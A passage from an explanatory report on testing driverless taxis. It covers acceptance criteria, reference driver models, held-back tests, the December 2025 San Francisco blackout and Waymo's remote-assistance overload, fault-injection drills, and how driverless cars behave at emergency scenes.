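The developer has to fix the acceptance criterion before testing. Otherwise a team that wanted a one-metre margin but saw the taxi stop with 30 centimetres left could decide that 30 centimetres was enough. ISO 34502 describes two common forms of criterion. One limits how often an unwanted behaviour may occur, either over hours of driving or within a particular scenario. The other compares the system with a reference driver, for example by requiring it to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human could prevent.

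A rate is easy to understand, but *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that it is difficult to prove a system has achieved one in each operating domain. A reference driver provides a standard for judging the system in every scenario, as long as someone can specify how that driver behaves.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark. The models apply when another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. If the model avoids the crash in simulation, the automated system should avoid it too.

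The first model detects a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the threat.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both benchmark models on 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary Americans' cars. They removed each driver's braking from the recording and let each model respond instead.

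| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the human driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed three times, all in cases where a car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation is. The second often braked at small sideways movements that a sensible driver would ignore. Olleja and colleagues conclude that neither is a good model of a competent and careful driver.

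The sample is small and includes only near-crashes, so none of the human drivers crashed. This makes the three crashes look worse than they should, but only a little, because crashes were under 0.5% of the events the researchers sampled from. The timing result is harder to dismiss, because most of the drivers braked before the first model did, even though two-thirds of them were under 35 and the researchers believe the group was no more careful than average. A regulator who relied on that model could excuse a system for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid.

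Reference driver models can also omit precautions that a careful person would take. If the first model reacted to the pedestrian behind the van as it does to a car cutting in, it would need about 24 metres to stop from 40 km/h, even on a dry road. It would hit her, so the taxi's failure would count as unpreventable. From 30 km/h it would need about 17 metres. A careful person slows down beside parked vans on a wet night, so a fair reference for this scenario has to include how the driver approaches the van as well as how they react to the pedestrian.

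### Severity, repeated runs and repairs

A pass rate doesn't measure how severe the failures are. Suppose one version of the taxi's software hits the pedestrian in four of 1,000 runs, always at 5 km/h, and another hits her in two runs, always at 35 km/h. The second version has the better pass rate, but each of its collisions carries 49 times the energy. For this reason, Feng and colleagues recorded the difference in speed at each crash. A developer can also record the margin in every near miss.

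The same concrete scenario can end differently between runs because of sensor noise and small differences in timing. If the taxi fails in 5% of repeats, it will pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. The tester would need about 60 clean runs to rule out a failure rate that high, by the 3/*n* formula. Repeats in a simulator add nothing if the noise and timing are identical in each one. The developer also has to report every run, since otherwise it could repeat a failed test until the taxi passed.

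A failure should lead to a change in the design and in the hazard analysis. The company could limit the taxi to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles on wet, unlit streets, so that it could stop in about 15 metres. It would then have to rerun the earlier tests, because a slower taxi may tempt drivers behind it to overtake where they can't see ahead. California DMV rules require manufacturers to describe how they ensure that tests are completed and how they deal with failures, so an official can ask to see this history.

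### Tests the developer has not seen

Engineers who repair one failure after another can gradually fit the software to the tests. If they know that the official test uses a white van and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second, they can adjust the taxi until it passes, perhaps without making it any safer beside a dark van. Developers can also cheat. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

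One remedy is for the regulator to keep some tests secret. Developers can reasonably object that they need to know what they must achieve, and that a secret test might demand something outside the system's operating domain. The regulator can meet both objections by publishing the logical scenario and the acceptance criterion, but choosing the concrete values on the day of the test. Developers then know that the taxi must stop for pedestrians between 1 and 1.8 metres tall, but not which combinations of height, speed and road surface it will face.

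The regulator can also use held-back tests to measure tuning to the published tests. If the taxi passes 198 of 200 published runs but only 180 of 200 held-back runs drawn from the same ranges, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator has to keep replacing the held-back tests, because each one stops being secret once a company has seen its result.

The new UN rules similarly allow an assessor to choose confirmatory tests after considering the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case, according to a European Commission note from April 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. For example, if the safety case claims that the taxi "stops for pedestrians in all lighting", the assessor could choose to test it on an unlit street.

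### When is the set of scenarios complete enough?

An assessor has to judge whether the gaps in a set of scenarios are tolerable. The PEGASUS method, as described in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), ends with a safety argument that compares the test evidence with claims defined beforehand. The assessor can trace that argument in both directions to check its coverage. Every hazard in the analysis should lead to at least one scenario, and every limit of the operating domain should appear in a parameter's range. If the taxi may drive at 50 km/h but the tests stop at 40, there is no test evidence for speeds above 40.

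Dividing the operating domain into logical scenarios makes this check manageable, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this division as a foundation for arguing that testing has covered the whole domain. The ranges also need evidence, because a company that took its pedestrian speeds from 50 people on one street may never have recorded a child running.

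Scenarios based on road conditions can also miss problems inside the system. ISO 34502's scenario analysis considers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves a classifier's mistakes and random hardware faults to analysis of the system itself. An assessor should therefore also expect scenarios from methods such as FMEA and STPA, including power cuts and emergency scenes, which need separate tests.

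Supervised driving can show how much is still missing from the set of scenarios. Suppose the company sorts 50,000 recorded encounters into kinds and finds 100 kinds that occurred only once. A formula developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the total number of encounters. Here that is 100 ÷ 50,000, or 0.2%. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its encounters, and it applies only to the streets and seasons in which the cars drove.

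At that level of coverage, a fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would still meet about 20 new kinds of encounter daily. Most would probably be harmless, but the assessor needs evidence of how the taxi responds to something unfamiliar, such as whether it slows down in time. More runs of the familiar scenarios cannot provide that evidence.

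## How can loss of power, networks or staff be tested?

Engineers call the loss of power, a network or staff a degraded condition, because something the system normally relies on is missing or impaired. These losses tend to affect a whole fleet of driverless taxis at once, and testing one taxi at one junction cannot show what happens when hundreds need help in the same hour. A developer therefore has to test the fleet and the organisation behind it as well as the car. Waymo's fleet went through an unplanned test of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

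### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reports. Traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo designs its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a taxi sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. In this form of remote assistance, the worker advises the car but does not steer it.

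Waymo (2026) later gave the CPUC a timeline. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the taxis had few problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the taxis' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, the remote staff fell behind, and taxis stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

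*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency departments, gives the city's account. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another to let more units in, and a third blocked a crew on its way to a different fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road.

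The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service, so ending new rides did not quickly clear the streets. SFMTA warns that its records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and that the taxis' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

### How many cars stopped?

Waymo logged 1,593 stoppages among the 829 vehicles it operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars stopped more than once. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a matching figure of just over 800 cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stoppages rather than vehicles. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

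More than 96% of the 1,593 stoppages ended with the car driving on, and Waymo had to retrieve the rest by hand. This is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals, just under 4% of the total. Many of the cars that drove on may have done so only after a remote worker answered, so the 96% may overstate how many recovered without help. In Waymo's favour, the 1,593 also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour.

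### Waymo's explanation and what it left out

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask for confirmation less often. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager telling the city that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

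Some outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's account instead suggests an overload: the requests arrived, but nobody was free to answer them. Outsiders cannot check this without the logs. It is also unclear why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. Waymo attributes it to the scale and persistence of the outage. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun sets just before 5 p.m. in San Francisco in late December and a car may be less sure of an unlit junction. A tester could check whether darkness matters by testing cars at the same junctions in daylight and in darkness.

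At a hearing on 9 January 2026, recorded in CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), Waymo's lawyer argued that even the number of stoppages was a trade secret. He said anyone could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. The judge asked how a number alone could be confidential, and Waymo released it three weeks later. SFCTA reports that in March Waymo still declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for its operating fleet, or when it would add capacity. The missing durations matter most, because a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each add one to the count.

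Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought the company could not handle so many requests at once and should have suspended the service as soon as cars got into trouble. Waymo told the city it had not stopped at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is a good reason to finish trips already under way, but a weaker reason to keep the service open until 5.55 p.m.

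Koopman's diagnosis fits the evidence, but the cars' design also contributed. Engineers had programmed the taxis to wait until somebody answered, even during rush hour.

Regulators have been slower to reach a view. The DMV and the CPUC were both looking into the incident within days (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). The figures above came from answers to the CPUC's questions, but the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September in the same proceeding, contains no finding about the blackout, and the proceeding remains open. In August, the commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

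### How a shared safeguard runs out

The blackout led to a common-cause failure, because one event disabled many cars at once. A taxi could usually cross a dark junction, and a single request for help usually got a prompt answer. But all the taxis relied on the same group of remote workers, and the blackout caused many requests at the same time. Futurism reports that Waymo runs remote assistance from what it calls "four geographically redundant locations". This protects the service if one site fails, but not if requests exceed the combined capacity of all four.

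An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 taxis are driving in a blacked-out area, and each reaches a dark junction every four minutes. Together they reach 200 dark junctions a minute. Twenty remote workers who each answer two requests a minute can handle 40. The ratio of one worker to 40 cars is close to Waymo's own. Waymo (2026) reported on its blog that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000.

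If 10% of encounters lead a car to ask for help, the staff receive about 20 requests a minute and are busy half the time. A car waits about 30 seconds, which is the time it takes to answer.

If cars make a request at 50% of junctions, the staff receive 100 requests a minute at first and a queue forms. Cars in the queue don't reach new junctions, so the queue stops growing once only 320 cars are moving. Those 320 meet 80 junctions a minute and make 40 requests, the most the staff can answer. The other 480 cars stand still, and each waits 480 ÷ 40, or 12 minutes.

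Suppose *N* cars each meet a junction every *T* minutes, a share *p* of these encounters prompts a request, and the staff answer *c* requests a minute. When the service is overloaded, *N* − *cT*/*p* cars are waiting for an answer, which here is 800 − 160/*p*.

| Share of encounters that prompt a request | Cars held at any time | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 30 seconds |
| 25% | 160 | 4 minutes |
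| 50% | 480 | 12 minutes |
| 100% | 640 | 16 minutes |

Overload begins at about 20%. Extra requests have almost no visible effect below that level, so a company can get through several small outages and conclude that its safeguard works. Once overload begins, the queue grows quickly. At 50%, it would reach about 220 cars in five minutes and 340 in ten, so a manager who took an hour to suspend the service would be far too late.

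Hiring ten more workers would cut the number of cars held from 480 to 320 and the wait to just over five minutes, but it would take 50 workers in all to prevent a queue. Reducing the share of encounters that prompt a request from 50% to below 20% would prevent a queue even with the original 20 workers. Waymo has taken broadly this approach by giving its cars more information about outages.

But the confirmation was itself a safeguard, so a company that removes it has to show that its cars cross dark junctions safely without it. The confirmations may not have added much safety, because remote workers make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A developer should therefore measure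 how often cars cross wrongly with and without confirmation before deciding how much to rely on either.

Fleet growth can use up the spare capacity even if the software stays the same. If the fleet in the example doubled to 1,600 cars and the staff stayed at 20, even the 10% case would take up all their time. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

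Putting a human driver in every car avoids the problem because the number of people available to help grows with the fleet. Tesla's representative told the CPUC that the blackout had not interrupted the company's rides in California, all of which had a driver on board.

### A test design for degraded conditions

Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that it was not an edge case, because "California loses power all the time". A developer can't predict every disaster and doesn't need to, because a car at a dark junction faces much the same problem whether a fire, an earthquake or a storm cut the power. So the tests can start from what the fleet depends on rather than from a list of disasters.

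The first step is to list those dependencies and the events that could remove each one. The table is a proposal for a taxi fleet.

| Dependency | What could remove it | How to test the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals and street lights | A power cut | Switch them off on a closed course, by day and by night |
| Mobile network | A power cut that outlasts the masts' batteries, or too many callers | Block, delay or drop the car's messages |
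| Remote staff | A surge in requests, illness, or a storm at one site | Run the centre short-staffed with simulated requests |
| Depots and charging | A power cut, or gridlock that keeps cars away | Begin a drill with low batteries and a closed depot |
| Recovery crews | Gridlock or damaged roads | Send crews out in heavy traffic and time them |

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Better handling of dark traffic signals could not have prevented this, so the row on charging is necessary.

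The second step is to remove the dependencies one at a time and then in combination. Five dependencies give five single losses and 26 combinations of two or more, few enough to simulate them all. Track tests and drills cost more, so they should focus on combinations with a common cause, such as a power cut that disables signals, depots and phone masts in the same evening.

The combinations matter because one loss can use up the spare capacity needed to cope with another. Suppose the taxi company loses half its remote staff, leaving ten workers who can answer 20 requests a minute. If cars request help at 10% of encounters, the workers can just keep up, and the company might record a pass. If requests rise to 50% of encounters while all 20 workers are present, cars wait 12 minutes. If both problems happen at once, 640 of the 800 cars are held and each waits 32 minutes, long enough for a burning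 building to be lost. Waymo has about half its remote staff in the Philippines, so one regional storm or cable fault could plausibly cause a loss on this scale.

The third step is fault injection, in which testers deliberately create a fault to see how the system responds. On a closed course, they can cut the car's connection as it reaches a dark junction. They can also delay an answer, repeat an old one or send a wrong one. Delay needs particular attention. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, messages between Waymo's cars and its remote staff took an average of 150 milliseconds one way for workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. No federal standard limits this delay.

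A half-second delay matters little to a stationary car, but during an overload an answer may arrive 12 minutes after the car's request, and by then a police officer may be standing in the junction. Testers should check that the car rechecks its surroundings before acting on the answer. Several companies told Markey that a car that loses contact with its staff will seek a minimal risk condition, often at the roadside. A test with one car may confirm this, but 500 cars in the same square mile will not all find kerb space. The developer has to simulate the whole fleet on the city's real streets, including parked cars and blocked lanes.

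The fourth step is to load-test the remote centre at full fleet size. Simulated cars can send requests to real workers, who see recorded scenes and answer as they would on duty. The test needs real workers because their speed under pressure is one of the main things the developer needs to know. It should use the lowest staffing of the week and a realistic amount of work from other cities, because staff who serve several cities will not all be free for one. It should also include calls to the emergency hotline, which will increase greatly during the same event.

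Testers should keep raising the load past the expected level until the service breaks. This shows how much larger an outage the service could survive than the one the developer expects, which a pass at the expected load does not. If the centre breaks at 20% and the developer expects 18%, there is almost no margin for error in the forecast.

The last step is to rehearse recovery. In the example, after the share of encounters that prompt a request falls back from 50% to 10%, the staff still need about 19 minutes to clear the backlog. Cars that have flat batteries or that remote instructions can't move need a crew, which has to get through the same traffic. The rehearsal should also cover who decides to suspend the service at six o'clock on a Saturday evening, and what numerical threshold triggers that decision.

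City agencies need to take part because they know which streets ambulances will use. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test facilities with city officials present. SFMTA asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet. It also asked the CPUC to have companies test those plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an invented emergency, and in road exercises where an agency requests them. Road exercises are more realistic, but one with hundreds of taxis could cause gridlock. A sensible compromise is to simulate the full fleet and check the simulation with a few dozen real cars on closed streets.

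### What should count as a pass?

No official pass mark exists for a fleet in a blackout, and the measures below are proposals:

- lane-minutes blocked, so that one car blocking one lane for 40 minutes counts the same as 20 cars blocking one each for two
- time to clear a blocked lane, reported as the median, the slowest 5% and the single worst case
- the share of stops that cars resolve without any help, separate from the share resolved by remote staff and by crews
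- the delay between the first sign of overload and the decision to suspend the service
- the number of emergency and public transport vehicles held up, and for how long.

No single figure is enough. In the invented example at 50%, every car eventually gets its answer and drives on, so the company could truthfully report that it retrieved none by hand, even though 480 were standing in the road. Waymo's 96% has the same limitation. Each of its 1,593 stoppages lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours in total, but the true figure could be many times higher.

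The developer should set the acceptance criterion before the drill. One possible criterion is that 95% of stopped cars clear the lane within three minutes, and none blocks it for more than ten, during a power cut across a third of the service area with the full fleet and the lowest normal staffing. City fire chiefs might reasonably ask for stricter limits near fire stations and hospitals.

A few successful drills prove little, as does a short run of incident-free miles. The safety case therefore has to rely more on measured margins, such as the point at which the remote centre can no longer cope, and on a design that reduces the need for help.

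### When hospitals go back to paper

Health services and government agencies usually plan to fall back on manual work when a computer system fails, but they seldom find out how well it works until they need it. On 12 May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected computers around the world, locking files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. Some trusts had infected machines, and others disconnected their systems as a precaution. Staff who could not open patients' records used pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some emergency departments sent patients elsewhere. With email down, some staff coordinated the response over WhatsApp on their own phones.

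The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally. The plan gave each organisation a role, yet when the attack came it was not immediately clear who should lead.

The safety case for the invented hospital's brain-scan software has a similar weakness, because the planned shutdown that tested its fallback removed only the AI. In an attack like WannaCry, radiologists could also lose the queue, patients' earlier scans and the system that sends their reports to the ward. The hospital therefore needs a second test with the network disconnected, which it can run on copies of old scans so no patient is at risk.

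The length of the test matters as much as its realism. Suppose five emergency scans arrive each hour. A radiologist can normally read six an hour, but only four during a network outage, when they have to read at the scanner's own screen and write reports by hand, so the backlog grows by one scan an hour. A 30-minute drill would look like a success, but after 12 hours, 12 scans would be waiting and a new patient would wait three hours. When the network came back, the radiologist could reduce the backlog by only one scan an hour, so clearing it would take another 12 hours, even if somebody else typed up the handwritten reports.

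To learn this, the hospital can time a few dozen manual readings instead of running a 12-hour drill. It can then compare the rate with the number of scans that arrive on a busy night and work out how long it can manage before it must call in a second radiologist or divert patients. The test should include junior doctors who have never worked without the software, since they may be on duty at night when it fails.

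## How can behaviour at emergency scenes be tested?

A driverless taxi can get in the way at a fire even when it has full power, a good network and plenty of remote staff. The people in charge of an emergency scene suspend the ordinary rules of the road. A police officer may wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one. Tape, flares or a hose may lie across a lane that the map shows as open, and a car that drives over the hose can cut off water to a crew inside the building. The car may need to reverse, or leave by a street that its navigation software would never choose. Driverless cars usually stop when in doubt, which can block the next ambulance.

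### NHTSA's demand and what followed

In a public letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. It had records of cars entering areas where crews were working, blocking ambulances and fire crews, and not reacting to warnings such as cones, flares or flashing lights. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". In ISO 21448, that term means that the design cannot handle the situation, even when every part works.

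The letter gave no counts and named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions several incidents from the preceding months. In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. Videos reportedly showed other Waymos blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene. Earlier, San Francisco's blackout had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

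NHTSA's letter promised only that the agency would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. It set no date for a fix and no standard for judging one, although *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) gave the end of July as the deadline. A week later, NHTSA had not opened an investigation and Waymo had declined to comment, according to *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026).

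Since then the agency has mostly prepared future rules. On 30 July it announced an update of its 2017 guidance that will cover emergency responders and remote assistance. The announcement, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, did not mention the meetings or any fixes companies had offered. Morrison also wants binding standards for "behavioral competencies", with tests, before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). City transport officials were still asking for help in September, when NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) listed "the inability to move AVs quickly from emergency scenes" among the problems the new guidance should address.

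### California's freeway bar

California acted more forcefully on the related problem of construction closures, which look much like emergency scenes, with cones, people and vehicles in lanes that are normally open. The DMV's freeway ban of 11 November, described earlier, came after three Waymo cars drove into such a closure on Route 101. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the department's objection to "recurring incursions" into places where people and equipment were at work. The restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents had not solved the problem.

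Waymo said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving elsewhere, affecting Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction was still in force on 18 November and will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

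Waymo's defence that nobody was hurt is weak, because there may simply have been no worker in the cars' path. Waymo also has to explain why its earlier corrections failed. A test that repeated the May and November closures would show only that the cars could now handle those. If the company instead simulated 300 other closures that its engineers had not used in the repair, and the cars entered none, the true rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* formula. A fleet that met 50 closures a day could then enter one every two days on average.

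Since April 2026, California's DMV has been able to restrict particular roads, hours or fleet sizes while the rest of a service continues. Before then, it could only suspend or revoke a whole permit, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

### The tools California gives responders

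California's 2024 law AB 1777 gives police and fire crews several ways to control a driverless car, and the DMV's 2026 rules add the details. A fire crew needs these tools to work together from the first call until the lane is clear, so checking each one separately would not be enough. The tests in this table are proposals.

| Tool | Requirement | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hotline | Remote staff who understand the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | A firefighter calls from a noisy street, and the clock runs until the car has moved |
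| Two-way voice at the car | A responder near the car can reach those staff within 30 seconds | An officer gives instructions beside a running pump, and the remote worker repeats them |
| Moving or immobilising the car | Remote staff can immobilise it, and responders can move it or have it moved | A crew in gloves moves the car at night, using only the published guide |
| Emergency geofence | The company directs its cars out of a closed area within two minutes of an official's message | An official closes an area, and testers time each step until the last car has left |

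The 30-second limit on the hotline covers only the time taken to answer a call. A quick answer helps a dispatcher very little if they then wait on hold, as happened during the blackout. A realistic test would place 31 calls, the number Waymo's hotline received that day, within half an hour at night, while the remote staff also handle their ordinary work.

A large emergency can also congest the mobile network. Responders' phones may have priority on it while the car's voice link and video feed to the remote worker do not. Congestion could disable the hotline, voice link, remote controls and geofence together, because all four need a network. Testers should use a private network on a closed course, or software that delays and drops the car's messages, because jamming a public network would be illegal and dangerous. They can then reduce capacity until something fails.

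A manual override, which lets a firefighter get in and move the car, can still work without a network. But Tesla aims to deploy its Cybercab without traditional controls, and NHTSA has proposed dropping its requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. The safety case for such a car would need to show another way to move it, such as having two people release the brakes and push it.

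Some of the responders who try to move the car in the test should have had no training with it. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, at over 150 agencies, but a major fire also draws crews from neighbouring towns, who may not have been trained.

Testers should also give conflicting orders. Suppose an officer tells a taxi to stay still because a hose is caught under its wheel, and a minute later the whole fleet receives an order to leave the area. The taxi has to obey the officer, and the developer must have decided that in advance.

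### What does "within two minutes" mean?

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the geofence rule as a duty to "direct" the fleet to leave the area within two minutes. This could mean that the company has two minutes to send the order, or that the cars must be gone by then.

Suppose an official closes an area one kilometre across. A car at the centre has to drive at least 500 metres to leave, which takes 45 seconds at 40 km/h but three minutes in traffic moving at 10 km/h. If the time limit covers the cars' departure, a company could break it through no fault of its own, but if it covers only sending the order to leave, a car could take half an hour to get out without breaking it. A test should therefore record when the company sent the order, when each car acknowledged it and when each car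 left.

Testers should also check the route out, since 50 taxis leaving by the street that the fire engines need would make matters worse. Some cars will have passengers, perhaps including a wheelchair user whose home is inside the area, and the company needs a safe place to let them out. If 200 cars are inside the area and 5% miss the message, ten will carry on as before. Resending it helps if the failures are random, but not if all ten cars are on the same congested street.

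A federal bill that Representative Kevin Mullin of California had introduced by the end of July 2026 would create similar duties nationwide. According to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), it would require a 30-second hotline, and cars would have to comply within two minutes with geofences lasting up to 72 hours. The bill would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how cars support responders.

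### Staging scenes with fire and police crews

A geofence cannot help a driverless taxi that reaches a crash before anyone has closed the area. The car has to recognise the scene by itself, and documents are poor evidence that it can. Waymo (2024) reports that an outside assessor found its first responder programme consistent with industry standards. That finding supports a claim about Waymo's training and procedures, but it is little evidence of how a car behaves when it encounters a fire hose.

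The developer can test behaviour at emergency scenes on a fire service training ground or a closed street. The proposed plan below has four factors, each with three values.

| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight | Street lights | Only the emergency vehicles' flashing lights |
| Equipment in the road | Cones and tape | A hose | Flares and smoke |
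| Directions | None | Hand signals | A torch signal that contradicts the traffic light |
| Emergency vehicles | One | Three | Eight |

These make 81 combinations, but the pairwise method described earlier can cover every pair of values in nine runs. At half an hour each, nine runs take a crew four and a half hours, compared with about 40 hours for all 81. The developer can simulate the full set, then stage the nine and any others in which the simulated car came close to failing. Some runs should use three taxis in a row, as on Route 101, to check whether the second and third repeat the first one's mistake.

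Fire and police officers should write down the correct response to each scene before the first run. They may disagree about whether a car that comes to a fire hose should reverse or wait, and the developer needs to settle that before designing for either. Early runs should use dummies and a safety driver. Real officers can take part once the car has passed these runs, and they should signal as they would to any motorist.

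Officers' gestures vary, which makes a national test difficult. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that federal standards and their test procedures must be objective. A mechanical dummy that repeats recorded gestures could meet that requirement, but developers might tune their cars to those recordings. The safety case should therefore also include runs with live officers.

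Some test runs should include scenes that resemble an emergency but aren't one, such as a fire engine parked outside a shop or a pedestrian waving to a friend. Otherwise, a car that stopped for every flashing light and raised hand would pass the whole test, then repeatedly block streets when there was no emergency.

Other runs should be unannounced, because a company that expects a drill can put its best remote staff on duty. The fire department could close a street on the taxis' usual routes, stage a scene there and ring the hotline as if the emergency were real. One senior person at the company should know about the exercise and be able to stop it if a genuine emergency begins.

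### Scoring the runs

The fire department and the developer should agree the acceptance criteria beforehand. These are possible starting points, not official limits.

| Measure | What to record | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the scene | Whether any part of the car crosses the boundary without permission | Never |
| Distance from crews | The closest approach, and the car's speed at that moment | At least two metres, and no faster than walking pace within ten |
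| Time to clear | How long the car blocks a vehicle or crew | 95% within 30 seconds, and none over two minutes |
| Compliance with directions | Whether the car obeys the first clear signal | 95%, with no dangerous mistakes |
| Work imposed on responders | The number of people who deal with the car, multiplied by the minutes they spend | None in 95% of runs |

The last measure shows how much of the crew is diverted, which time alone does not. If two members of a four-person crew spend three minutes on a car, that takes six person-minutes away from the emergency and leaves half the crew to handle it during that time. Morrison told Bloomberg that people arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off."

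The developer should report the five results separately, because leaving quickly does not make up for driving into the scene. It should also not overstate what they prove. Even if the vehicle never entered the scene in sixty runs, its failure rate could still be 5%, so staged scenes are more useful for finding faults than for showing that a system is safe.

### How do human drivers compare?

People also block ambulances and drive around cones, and NHTSA's letter notes that they can be fined or jailed for impeding emergency crews. But the letter gives no rate of interference for human drivers or driverless cars, so it cannot show which interfere more often. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes does not show this either, because it leaves out cases where a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

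California's new immobilisation reports will provide some of the evidence, because they record when a stopped car got in the way of emergency crews. They do not cover human drivers. They also count only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely, so they would omit a taxi that blocked a fire engine for five minutes and then drove itself away after advice from a remote worker.

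Testers could compare driverless cars directly with ordinary drivers by sending both through staged scenes, without telling the drivers what they would meet. Suppose people drove into the scene in 10% of runs and driverless cars in 2%. Testers would need about 140 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs would take up a lot of working fire crews' time, so most of the human runs would probably have to take place in a driving simulator, with a smaller number on the training ground to check that people behave the same way in both.

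## What must be monitored after deployment, and when must the case be reopened?

Some claims in a safety case can only be checked once the system is in service, and a claim that was true at launch can become false later. The UL 4600 standard addresses both problems with safety performance indicators, which are in-service measurements that show whether a claim still holds.

### From a claim to a response

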